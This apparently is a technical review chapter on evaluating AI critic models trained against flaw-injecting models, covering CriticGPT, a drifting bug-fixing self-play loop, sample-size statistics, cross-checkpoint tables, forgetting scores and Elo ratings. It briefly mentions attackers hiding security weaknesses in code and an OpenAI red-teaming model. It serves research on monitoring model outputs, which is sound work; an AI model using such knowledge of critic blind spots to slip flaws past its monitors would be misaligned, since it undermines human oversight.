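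Benchmarks from 2026 collect natural errors from other kinds of work. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science, where process reward models tended to overlook errors and general language models tended to flag too many. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels the steps of agents that use tools such as web search. These agents make mistakes that have no counterpart in ProcessBench. But *Reasoning Jury* (August 2026) still reports that very few data sets are available for finding defects in reasoning, and it relies mainly on the two from 2025, Pandit and colleagues' benchmark and DeltaBench.

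Errors from 2024 models are still useful for comparing checkpoints of a small critic, because a steady fall in its performance on any natural errors is a warning. Good performance on them is poor evidence that the critic would catch the mistakes of current models. To test that, the trainer should add a smaller set of recent errors and report the results on it separately.

### Inserted and detected bugs at OpenAI

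McAleese and colleagues were among the first to compare a critic's results on inserted and natural errors. They tested their critic, CriticGPT, on two sets of buggy code. In the first, contractors had inserted the bugs and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three tries. The second contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from answers that a reviewer had marked down for a clear problem.

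The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find. The natural bugs are not a representative sample of ChatGPT's mistakes either, because a person had already caught every one of them. The set therefore excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones a critic would be most useful for.

On inserted bugs, reviewers preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 67%. The human critiques were better on the natural bugs, which are easier for people to spot, so overfitting does not explain the whole difference.

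CriticGPT normally used a search procedure that generated many critiques and kept the best. Without the search, it was a better critic than ChatGPT on inserted bugs but could miss more of the clear and severe problems in naturally buggy code. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This resembles drift, although people inserted the bugs and no injector was adapting.

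Inserted bugs were still worth training on. CriticGPT was trained with less computing power than ChatGPT, and it made fewer but more accurate claims. It caught more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. In automated tests, critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both sets.

Later results are also mixed. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to repair bugs that an agent had planted in machine learning projects. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems reported by software users, rose from 24% to 33%. Training on injected bugs can therefore help with natural ones, at least when the task is repair and the injector isn't itself being trained. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs, hoping this would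 produce bugs closer to a model's natural mistakes. When Choi and colleagues tried something similar for bug fixing, the bugs became less like natural mistakes.

### A bug-fixing loop that drifted

Choi and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, as both the bug generator and the fixer. In each round, the generator receives a programming task with a correct solution and writes four buggy versions. The fixer gets the task, the buggy program and the output of the failed tests, and makes four attempts at each bug. The generator earns 1 if the fixer succeeds in 25% to 75% of its attempts, −0.2 if it always or never succeeds, and −1 if the bug is invalid. With four attempts, a bug fixed once earns as much as one fixed three times.

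To test for drift, they built BugSourceBench, which holds four buggy programs for each of 127 tasks that the loop never trained on. The task and its tests stay the same, and only the origin of the bug changes:

- annotators inserted one to four small mistakes into a correct solution;
- annotators edited a failed attempt by gpt-5-mini, leaving it wrong;
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct tried to solve the task and failed;
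- gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, tried and failed.

Choi and colleagues call the first source "human", but annotators injected those bugs deliberately. Only the last two sources contain purely natural errors. A bug's origin makes a large difference even to strong models. Given test output, the Claude Sonnet model they tested fixed 81.1% of the annotators' bugs but only 44.9% of those from either model.

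The curves show that, inside the loop, the generator and fixer each improved against the other, as expected. When Choi and colleagues held the fixer at one checkpoint, its success rate fell as the generator trained, so the bugs were getting harder. When they held the generator fixed, the success rate rose as the fixer trained. On BugSourceBench, however, the fixer improved early and then got worse, most clearly on the two sources that involved annotators.

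Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from training tasks. The fixer trains on some of these alongside the generated bugs. The generator gets a small bonus when its edits are closer to the reference edits, as measured by embeddings, than its recent output was. The table gives the share of bugs each fixer repaired in one attempt. "Fixer only" means the fixer was trained against a generator that never changes, with the reference bugs mixed in.

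| Source of the bugs | Untrained model | Fixer only | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' bugs | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Edited gpt-5-mini bugs | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen bugs | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss bugs | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

In this table, ordinary self-play beats the untrained model on every source, including the annotators' bugs, even though the curves show a decline on those bugs. The table and curves probably differ because Choi and colleagues chose checkpoints using a separate set of 81 tasks, which would favour a checkpoint from before the worst of the decline. If so, drift would do more harm than the table shows if a trainer kept the last checkpoint.

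The paper is inconsistent about the annotators' bugs. Its text gives 30.8% for the untrained model and 30.7% for the fixer-only model, but those are the figures for edited gpt-5-mini bugs. A separate comparison lists self-play at 31.7% on the annotators' bugs, about half the 63.7% above, without explaining the difference. The average in the same row agrees with the 31.7%, so it isn't a single mistyped number. The 31.7% could come from a late checkpoint, which would mean self-play had lost almost half of the model's original ability on these bugs. This would be the strongest evidence of drift in the paper. The 31.7% could equally come from a faulty run.

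Ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest that the two parts of the remedy are more effective together. Mixing in reference bugs alone raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the resemblance bonus alone raised it to 30.9%, but the combination raised it to 36.1%. When the reference bugs also updated the generator, the average fell to 33.6%. As few as 50 reference bugs helped. Using separate models for the two roles did not prevent drift, which suggests that the reward caused it.

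The choice of reference bugs steers what the fixer learns. With only the annotators' inserted bugs as references, it repaired 67.5% of that kind, more than with the full mixture. With only model-written references, it did better on both kinds of model bug than ordinary self-play. (The published averages for these two versions appear to be swapped. The four sources average 32.0% for the first and 34.5% for the second.)

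The comparison favours the anchored method because the reference bugs and the test bugs come from the same four sources. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, the anchored method repaired 60.3%, against 58.7% for ordinary self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model. Its lead over self-play shrinks from 7.0 points on BugSourceBench to 1.6, so much of the benefit may depend on having reference bugs that resemble the test bugs. But access to the reference bugs can't explain the whole lead on BugSourceBench, because the fixer-only model had them too.

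These results are for a fixer, which is told that the program is broken and which tests fail. A critic also has to recognise correct work, and fix rates don't measure false alarms. The fixer could also have got worse at writing code without getting worse at finding the bug. The experiment is good evidence that a loop rewarded only for validity and difficulty can drift, but nobody has published the same curves for a critic.

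### How much 127 tasks can show

With 127 tasks, each one is worth 0.8 percentage points. If the true success rate is p and the test has n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Flawed items | Value of one item | 95% margin near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 81 (Choi and colleagues' checkpoint selection) | 1.2 points | ±10.9 points |
| 127 (their main test) | 0.8 points | ±8.7 points |
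| 517 (their larger test set) | 0.2 points | ±4.3 points |
| 1,700 (Chen and colleagues' version of ProcessBench) | 0.06 points | ±2.4 points |

Only flawed items count towards a critic's catch rate, so a balanced test of 127 items would give a margin of error of about 12 points. Steps from the same solution also tend to be right or wrong together. Pandit and colleagues' 1,860 labelled steps come from 200 solutions to 80 problems, so the real margin is closer to what 80 or 200 items would give.

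Comparing two checkpoints on the same items can be much more precise, because most items are easy or hard for both and cancel out. Let b be the number of flaws that only the newer checkpoint catches and c the number that only the older one catches. The change in catch rate is (b − c) / n, with a margin of about

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the older checkpoint catches 64 of 127 flaws and the newer one catches 74, a gain of 7.9 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 12 points, so the gain could easily be chance. If the newer checkpoint catches 14 flaws that the older one missed and misses 4 that it caught, comparing them flaw by flaw gives a margin of 6.4 points, and the gain is probably real. If it instead catches 35 new flaws and misses 25 old ones, the gain is the same but the margin is back to about 12 points. The trainer therefore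 has to save the verdict on every item as well as the total.

The totals Choi and colleagues published are enough to judge only some of their comparisons. Ordinary self-play fixed 11 of the 127 Qwen bugs and the anchored method fixed 27. Even if the two methods fixed entirely different bugs, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. On the gpt-oss bugs, ordinary self-play fixed 16 and the anchored method fixed 27, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many bugs both methods fixed. If the anchored method fixed the same 16 and 11 more, the gain is clear, but if there was no overlap, such a split would occur by chance about 13% of the time. On the annotators' bugs, the two methods differ by fewer than two tasks, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

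These calculations only account for chance in which tasks are in the test. Training results also vary by chance, which only repeated runs can measure. When Choi and colleagues started from a different model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the anchored method again averaged higher, at 30.5% against self-play's 21.6%. That is more convincing than a narrow margin in a single run. In the same experiment, self-play scored below the untrained model on the annotators' bugs, 50.8% against 51.6%, but this difference is about one task.

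A trainer can calculate in advance how many flawed items the set needs. If about 15% of verdicts change between two checkpoints, roughly 470 flawed items give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall.

### Choosing a checkpoint without overfitting the test

Even if nobody trains the critic on the fixed set, using the set to choose a checkpoint tends to inflate the chosen checkpoint's score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and chance shifts each one's score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. With a hundred checkpoints, the excess is about 7.5 points. A trainer who reports the chosen checkpoint's score on the same items counts this excess as improvement.

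The same effect can look like drift. If the trainer picks the highest point on a noisy curve, later checkpoints will usually score lower even when the critic hasn't changed. A real decline should continue over several checkpoints, reappear in a second run, and show up in a paired comparison on items that weren't used to pick the peak.

The usual protection is to choose the checkpoint on one set and report results on another, as Choi and colleagues did with their 81 and 127 tasks. Their final scores are free of this bias, although 81 tasks are only a rough guide to which checkpoint is best. Over a longer project, a trainer who adjusts the rewards, the data mix and the stopping point after looking at the same test gradually fits all of them to that test. A third set, left unused until the end, shows how much of the improvement was real.

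The contents of the selection set matter as well as its size. For most of their project, McAleese and colleagues judged critics mainly by how often the critics caught inserted bugs. This favours critics that specialise in such bugs, so a trainer worried about drift should choose checkpoints by how well they catch natural errors, with a limit on the false alarm rate.

### What a fixed set misses

A fixed set can't contain kinds of error that appeared after its makers finished it. ProcessBench, for example, has no errors like an agent misusing a search tool. Adding a small batch of current models' errors each year helps, provided the trainer keeps the old items unchanged and reports scores on the old and new items separately. Otherwise a change in the test would look like a change in the critic.

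Contamination means that a model has seen the test items, or their answers, during training. ProcessBench takes its problems from four public test sets, and its labels have been online since December 2024, so a newer base model may have been trained on both. That would inflate the scores of every checkpoint built on that model. The trend across checkpoints is less affected because they all start with the same advantage. This no longer holds if the loop's own training data include the test problems. A much higher score on old problems than on new ones of similar difficulty suggests contamination.

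Forgetting is the hardest loss to notice. If one kind of flaw makes up 2% of a set of 200 flawed items, a critic could stop catching all four examples and its score would fall by only two points. If the set has no examples of that kind, the score won't change at all. This is the case for flaws hidden on purpose, such as the security weaknesses that Pahwa and colleagues' attackers hid in code, because the set contains only honest mistakes. An injector may have written many such flaws early in training, and the critic may have learned to catch them and then lost the ability. To find out, the trainer has to test the critic on flaws that earlier injectors wrote.

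## Testing every critic checkpoint against every injector checkpoint

The trainer can find out which old flaws a critic has forgotten by running every saved critic on flaws from every saved injector. The results go into a cross-checkpoint table, with a row for each critic, a column for each injector and a catch rate in each cell. The win rate logged during training covers only the diagonal of this table, where each critic is tested against the injector from its own round.

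### Building the table

An injector normally finishes its flaw before the critic sees it. The trainer can therefore show the same flaw bank to any critic, including critics that don't exist yet. The procedure is:

1. Save both models at the same points in training, starting before the first game.
2. As when measuring variety, have every injector checkpoint alter the same held-out solutions under the same settings.
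3. Store the alterations that pass the validity check as one bank per injector.
4. Run every critic on every bank, and on one shared set of correct items.
5. Enter the catch rates in the table, and each critic's false alarm rate in an extra column.

Testing T checkpoints of each model takes T rounds of generation and T² critic passes, each over one bank. Ten checkpoints of each, with 200 flaws per bank, need 2,000 valid flaws and 20,000 verdicts, plus 2,000 verdicts on 200 correct items. If a quarter of the alterations pass the validity check, roughly the rate for Chen and colleagues' injector 1, the banks take 8,000 attempts. Checking by repeated completion adds several solutions per attempt, so writing the banks can take more compute than judging them. An eleventh checkpoint of each model would add one bank and 21 cells without changing the existing ones.

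The injectors will succeed on different problems, which makes their banks harder to compare. Suppose ten injectors each make eight attempts per problem, and each attempt independently has a 25% chance of passing. Each injector then has a valid flaw for about 90% of the problems, but all ten have one for only about 35%. Comparing the banks on that 35% is fairest, though it over-represents problems that are easy to corrupt. If the table looks much the same with all the problems included, the mismatch probably doesn't matter.

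### Two loops that look alike from round to round

Two hypothetical training loops show why the trainer needs to test more than neighbouring checkpoints against each other. In the first, the critic and the injector each gain one unit of skill per round. The earlier skill formula then gives a catch rate of 50% when both come from the same round, 73% when the critic is one round ahead, 88% when it is two ahead and 95% when it is three ahead.

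| Steady progress | Injector 0 | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Injector 4 | Injector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 0 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Critic 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Critic 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Critic 3 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Critic 4 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Critic 5 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |

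In the other loop, the injector rotates between arithmetic slips, misread conditions and missing cases. Each critic catches 50% of the current round's flaws. It does best on the previous round's flaws, which it has just trained on, catching 73% of them. It does worst on flaws from two rounds ago, catching 27%, and the injector returns to that type next. For flaws from three rounds ago, the rate is 50% again.

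| Three-step cycle | Injector 0 | Injector 1 | Injector 2 | Injector 3 | Injector 4 | Injector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 0 | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Critic 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Critic 2 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| Critic 3 | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Critic 4 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Critic 5 | 27% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 73% | 50% |

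Both loops have an in-loop catch rate of 50% in every round. In both, each new critic also catches 73% of the previous injector's flaws, so a trainer who tests only against the previous checkpoint would see steady improvement in either loop. The loops first differ when a critic is tested against the injector from two rounds earlier, where it catches 88% of the flaws in one loop and 27% in the other. Detecting this gap takes very little data. With 20 flaws in a cell, the critic would catch about 18 in the first loop and 5 in the second.

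### Recognising the patterns

Even a table of two critics and two injectors is enough to answer some questions that the win rate leaves open. The rise in the in-loop catch rate from 50% to 73% had three possible explanations, and we can use the two off-diagonal cells to distinguish between them.

| What changed | New critic, new flaws | New critic, old flaws | Old critic, new flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
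| Critic gained one unit | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| Injector lost one unit | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Critic gained three, injector gained two | 73% | 95% | 12% |

Larger tables, with critics in rows and injectors in columns, show five main patterns.

| Pattern | How the catch rates change |
|---|---|
| Progress by both models | They rise down each column and fall from left to right along each row. |
| Forgetting | They rise down a column, then fall and stay low. |
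| Cycling | They rise and fall repeatedly down a column, and critics several rounds apart have similar rows. |
| One-sided race | If only the critic improves, they rise down the columns but barely change along the rows. If only the injector improves, they fall along the rows but barely change down the columns. |
| Specialisation | They are high just below the diagonal, where each critic faces the injector it has just trained against, and change little elsewhere. |

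An injector can specialise too, producing flaws that fool the critic it trained against but not the others. This seemed to happen with most of what Chen and colleagues' injector 1 learned.

If a critic's row drops in every column at once and its false alarm rate has dropped as well, the critic may have become less likely to flag anything, rather than have forgotten how to detect errors.

A run can lose its best model by specialising against the current opponent. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, evolved two populations of simulated creatures that competed to stay close to a cube. They tabulated results for the best creature from roughly every tenth generation. In one population, the eleventh of these creatures beat every opponent in the table, early and late. A newer creature still replaced it by getting slightly closer to the cube against the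 current opponent. The other population soon found a strategy that countered the newer creature but would have lost to the older one. A critic's trainer could lose a good checkpoint in the same way by keeping only the latest one.

### Tables from robots and games

The method comes from research on competitive coevolution in the 1990s. In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Their plots fill only the diagonal of the table and one side of it. The full table, which also includes later opponents, is called a master tournament. Floreano and Mattiussi, in slides for their textbook on bio-inspired artificial intelligence, date it to a 1997 paper by Floreano and Nolfi. They add that the tournament showed progress in the robots only during the first 20 generations.

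In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano evolved controllers in simulation for two small wheeled robots, a predator with a camera and a prey that could move twice as fast. They then tested the best predator from each of 100 generations once against the best prey from every generation. The paper shows the results beside an ideal table, in which both sides progress steadily and predators beat all earlier prey and lose to all later prey. In the real table, predators' wins and losses looked much the same against earlier prey as against later prey.

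The robots' behaviour explained the result. Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still, so the prey started moving fast, and the chasers couldn't keep up. Predators then did better by waiting for the prey to come close. Staying still is safest against a predator that waits, so the prey went back to it and the cycle started again.

The table would have been poor evidence of cycling without a look at the behaviour. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, examined 22 published plots of the kind Cliff and Miller proposed. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten were irregular patchworks. None had the regular diagonal stripes of the invented cycle above.

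To find out what causes a patchwork, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors. When strategies could change smoothly, the players cycled regularly and the plot showed stripes. With a more complicated encoding of strategies, the players cycled irregularly and the plot became a patchwork. They then picked parents at random, so winners were no more likely to reproduce. The strategies drifted randomly, and the plot was again a patchwork.

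They distinguished irregular cycling from random wandering by recording which moves dominated in each generation. The moves tended to follow one another in the same order under irregular cycling, but not under random wandering. For an injector, the trainer can plot the share of each flaw type by round. Cycling is a good explanation if arithmetic slips come back each time the critic's catch rate on them has dropped, but not if flaw types come and go regardless of what the critic can catch.

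Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, made similar tables for reinforcement learning. Their game was ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and players could remember the last three rounds. For each way of choosing training opponents, they saved 100 checkpoints from one run and played 30 games for each cell of the table.

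A player trained only against its current self learned to beat its latest predecessor, but its results against older versions varied between wins and losses. A player trained against opponents from its whole history beat most of its earlier versions. A player trained against only the more recent half of its history usually beat those versions and lost to the ones just older than the cutoff. A critic trained on flaws from only the last few injectors could show a similar drop in its table, starting just past the oldest of those injectors.

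The cycling player's checkpoints were still useful as a group. Hernandez and colleagues compared sets of checkpoints by letting each side choose the best mixture from its own set, and the cycling player's set did at least as well as the others. They suggest that this player had quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, which can be mixed to form almost any strategy in the game. By the same reasoning, pooling a cycling injector's banks might produce good training data even though each bank is narrow.

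A more recent table, in *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026), comes from a simulated badminton game. Ding tested checkpoints against 30 saved opponents from one training run, with 200 rallies per cell. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but patches away from the diagonal break this order, which Ding attributes to differences in playing style. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the closest large-scale example with language models, reports that later checkpoints of OpenAI's red-teaming model were almost always better than earlier ones against all the defender checkpoints.

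Chen and colleagues' win rates form a small table of this kind for injectors and critics, but three injectors and two critics are too few to show an earlier strategy returning.

### Forgetting scores and residuals

Real tables are seldom tidy enough to read by eye, so it helps to reduce them to a few numbers. Let C(t, j) be the catch rate of critic t on bank j. The forgetting score is the best catch rate that any earlier critic had on the bank, minus the current one:

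F(t, j) = max C(s, j) over all s < t, minus C(t, j)

In the steady-progress table, critic 5 beats every earlier critic on every bank, so all its scores are negative. In the cycle, critic 5 scores 46, 0, 23, 46, 0 and 23 points on banks 0 to 5, an average of 23. The score does not cover flaws that no critic ever learned to catch.

Taking the highest of several noisy catch rates inflates the score, as it does when choosing a checkpoint. To avoid this, the trainer can pick the best earlier critic using half the problems and measure the drop on the other half.

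Residuals measure how far the table departs from a simple ranking. The trainer converts each catch rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits

log-odds ≈ m + r(t) − k(j)

Here m is an overall level, and r(t) and k(j) are essentially ratings of critic t's general strength and bank j's general difficulty. The residual is a cell's actual log-odds minus the fitted value. A positive residual means the critic does better on that bank than expected from its general strength and the bank's general difficulty.

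For steady progress, the log-odds are exactly t − j, so every residual is zero. In the cycle, the log-odds in each row and column average zero, so the fit predicts 50% everywhere and leaves residuals of +1 in the 73% cells and −1 in the 27% cells. Averaging the residuals along each diagonal makes a regular cycle easy to spot, because the average rises and falls as the distance between checkpoints grows. If the cycle is irregular, the residuals along each diagonal may average to zero.

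Part of every residual is due to chance. With 200 flaws in a cell, the log-odds vary by a standard deviation of about 0.14 when the catch rate is near 50%, and about 0.32 when it is near 95%. So a residual of 0.5 is strong evidence in the middle of the range but weak evidence near the top. Like d′, log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and adding half a flaw to each count fixes this too.

Forgetting scores and residuals can disagree. If a critic gets worse on every bank by the same amount in log-odds, the fit lowers r(t) and leaves no residual, but the forgetting scores rise. If a critic improves a lot on one bank and slightly on the others, the forgetting scores stay negative while the residuals show specialisation.

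### Thinning the table and sizing its cells

A run with 100 checkpoints would need 10,000 passes over the banks. Miconi and Channon evolved creatures for 500 generations and sampled every tenth generation, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. They argue that this mainly removes short-term detail and makes long-term trends easier to see.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle, though. In the cycle above, a trainer who kept only rounds 0 and 3 would find 50% in all four cells and might conclude that neither model had changed. Uneven spacing makes this much less likely. Rounds 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 include both short and long gaps, and they need 64 cells instead of the 484 needed to test all 22 rounds.

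Leaving out the cells above the diagonal saves almost half the work, and is reasonable if the only worry is that the critic forgets old flaws. But those cells show how old critics do on newer flaws, so without them the trainer has little evidence on whether the injector is improving.

The number of flaws per cell determines how precisely the cell estimates the success rate. For rates near 50%, Ding's 200 rallies per cell give a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, while the 30 games per cell used by Hernandez and colleagues give about 18. Together, cells of 30 games can still reveal a broad pattern, since a block of 100 cells contains 3,000 games.

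Averaging helps less with flaw banks. Ten critics that judge the same bank all face the same 200 flaws, and if those happen to be easy, the whole column is too high. Resampling problems accounts for this. The trainer draws problems at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original set, then rebuilds the table from their flaws. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for a cell or a forgetting score gives its interval. In a table of 100 cells, about five true values will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, so a single odd cell is weak evidence. Several neighbouring cells that deviate in the same direction are stronger evidence, unless they all lie in one column, where one unusual bank could shift them all.

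The choice of opponents also adds uncertainty. Ding compared two versions of the badminton training against six shared opponents, with 1,200 rallies for each version. If the rallies were the only source of chance, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points either way. Resampling the results from the six opponents gave a lead of 9 to 25 points, a range twice as wide.

### Opponents that the run never produced

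A table covers only opponents from its own run, so a critic can beat all its predecessors on every bank and still be weak against an injector that developed differently.

Nolfi and Floreano found that robots from runs with better master tournament tables do not always beat robots from other runs. In some runs, they evaluated robots against opponents from all earlier generations instead of only the last ten. The tables then came much closer to the ideal, and the robots tended to do better than those from ordinary runs. They repeated the comparison after giving the prey a camera. Using all earlier opponents again produced more progress in the master tournament, but when robots from the two kinds of run met, the ordinary ones tended to win. Results varied widely between runs, so the experiments do not establish which way of choosing opponents is better.

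Miconi and Channon ran a similar check on several creatures from one population that had beaten every opponent in their own table. Against a set of opponents that included creatures from another run, two of them came close to the maximum of 150 wins, while others won far fewer.

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) reports a larger comparison, with four training methods and ten runs of each. The best predator from each run faced the best prey from all forty. Scores ranged from 0, for never catching the prey, to 1, for catching it immediately. Predators that had trained against a growing archive of past opponents averaged 0.28. Another method kept changes only if they also helped against opponents that the predators had not trained against, and its predators averaged 0.57. One of these predators was generally effective, but when a prey from another run moved back and forth,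 it spun on the spot without catching it.

A trainer with two injector-critic runs can do the same test by giving each run's critics the other run's banks. With ten checkpoints in each run, this adds 200 cells but requires no new flaws. The runs should use different base models or different injector instructions, because two injectors that differ only in their random seed may rarely produce the same kinds of flaw. If the critics do well on their own run's banks and poorly on the other's, they have probably specialised in their own injector, even if their own table shows steady progress. The trainer should first compare an untrained critic's results on both runs' banks to check that the other run's aren't just harder.

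## Rating checkpoints with Elo-style scores

Testing ten critics on ten flaw banks gives a hundred catch rates, which are hard to show as one training curve. Elo ratings, devised for chess, reduce the table to one number per checkpoint, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one checkpoint beats the other. This works well when both models improve steadily. If they cycle, the ratings can stay flat or climb every round, depending on which checkpoints the trainer tests against each other.

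### The formula for two populations

If a critic has rating R and an injector has rating S, the predicted chance that the critic catches a valid flaw is

P(catch) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R) / 400))

This is the earlier skill formula in different units. In log-odds it becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (R − S) × ln(10) / 400

so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points. A critic 174 points ahead of an injector catches 73% of its flaws, and one 400 points ahead catches ten out of eleven.

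Unlike chess players, critics only face injectors, but two critics can still be compared if they have judged the same banks. Each prediction depends only on the critic's rating minus the injector's, so adding 100 points to every rating doesn't change any prediction. The trainer therefore has to anchor the scale, for example by fixing the rating of injector 0's stored bank at 0.

Some researchers instead make all the ratings sum to zero, but then the ratings of old checkpoints change whenever new ones are added. In the steady-progress example, critic 0 would be rated −434 after six rounds and −782 after ten, even though the critic itself hadn't changed.

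Because the games contain only flawed work, a critic can also gain points just by flagging more. If the critics give suspicion scores, the trainer can set their thresholds so that they all have the same false alarm rate before fitting the ratings.

### Fitting all the games at once

The best way to rate saved checkpoints is to find the ratings that make the whole set of verdicts most likely. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that at the best fit, each player's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. Very different tables of results can have the same totals, and therefore the same ratings.

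Elo's original method updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, describe these updates as small steps towards the all-at-once fit. Sequential updating suits people, whose skill changes between games, but a saved checkpoint never changes. With K at 32, a checkpoint's rating against evenly matched opponents would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 50 points, however many games it played. The final value also depends on the order of the games.

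We can illustrate the all-at-once fit with Chen and colleagues' published win rates. With injector 0 set at 0 and all six rates weighted equally, the fitted scores are 216 for critic 0, 375 for critic 1, 74 for injector 1 and 71 for injector 2. The first round of training raised the critic's score by 159 points and the injector's by 74, while the second barely changed the injector's score.

These ratings reproduce every win rate to within 2 percentage points. That is weak evidence for the model, because the fit adjusts four ratings to match only six rates. The fit also obscures the sign that injector 1 had specialised against critic 0.

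### Ratings for steady progress and for a cycle

The two constructed cross-checkpoint tables differ only in cells where the injector and critic are two or more rounds apart. Under steady progress, each round adds one unit of log-odds to both models. In the cycle, every row and column of the full table averages 50%, so equal ratings match all the row and column totals. In each fit below, an injector gets the same rating as the critic from its round.

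| Table and cells used | Critic 0 | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Critic 4 | Critic 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, all cells | 0 | 174 | 347 | 521 | 695 | 869 |
| Cycle, all cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle, same and neighbouring rounds only | 0 | 174 | 347 | 521 | 695 | 869 |

The last row follows from a chain of comparisons:

1. Injector 0 is the anchor, at 0. Critic 0 catches 50% of its flaws, so critic 0 is also at 0.
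2. Critic 1 catches 73% of injector 0's flaws, which puts it at 174.
3. Critic 1 catches 50% of injector 1's flaws, so injector 1 is at 174 too.
4. Critic 2 catches 73% of injector 1's flaws, which puts it at 347, and so on.

The other neighbouring cells also match these ratings. Critic 0 is rated 174 points below injector 1, so it should catch 27% of injector 1's flaws, and it does. The fit has no error on the games it used. But it predicts that critic 5 will catch over 99% of injector 0's flaws, when the true figure is 27%. Over the 20 cells left out of the fit, its average error is 50 percentage points, compared with 16 for guessing 50% every time.

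*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that this is a general problem. If the log-odds don't fit a single scale, the final ratings depend on who plays whom, even with unlimited games. The proof uses the same kind of chain, in which a rating difference is the sum of the log-odds along a path of games, and different paths give different sums. Between critic 5 and injector 0, the path through neighbours adds up to +5, while the direct comparison gives −1. The paper also shows that each pattern of matches has exactly one best set of ratings, provided that some path of games connects every pair of players, so the fitting software will return a single answer without any warning.

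Adding a few games between more distant checkpoints doesn't necessarily help. If a long run of the same cycle includes games between checkpoints up to two rounds apart, the fitted ratings fall by about 30 points per round. The full table gives flat ratings only when it covers complete cycles. With five rounds instead of six, some critics would be rated about 30 points above or below the average.

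### When one number is enough

Balduzzi and colleagues show that one rating per player can reproduce every win probability if and only if three log-odds sum to zero for every trio of players who all play each other: those of the first beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. In rock-paper-scissors with 73% win rates, the sum is about 3.

More generally, any complete table of log-odds splits into a part that ratings can fit and a cyclic part that they can't. In a cross-checkpoint table, the cyclic part corresponds to the residuals described earlier.

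Critics don't play each other, so the smallest loop in a cross-checkpoint table has two critics and two banks. Elo-style ratings can fit this loop exactly only if one critic's lead over the other, in log-odds, is the same on both banks. In the constructed cycle, critic 2 is two units worse than critic 1 on injector 0's bank but one unit better on injector 1's, so no pair of critic ratings can fit both results.

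A cyclic part in this mathematical sense does not prove that the models are cycling. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) considers three players with a clear order. Suppose the first beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. Elo rates the second player 77 points above the first, because the second wins more games overall, and wrongly predicts that the second will win 61% of the games between them.

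Critics are never compared directly with each other, so their ratings can't contradict a head-to-head result in this way. But a new critic that is slightly better on old banks and much better on recent ones also violates the condition, even though it has forgotten nothing. The pattern of residuals along the table's diagonals helps distinguish such uneven gains from cycling.

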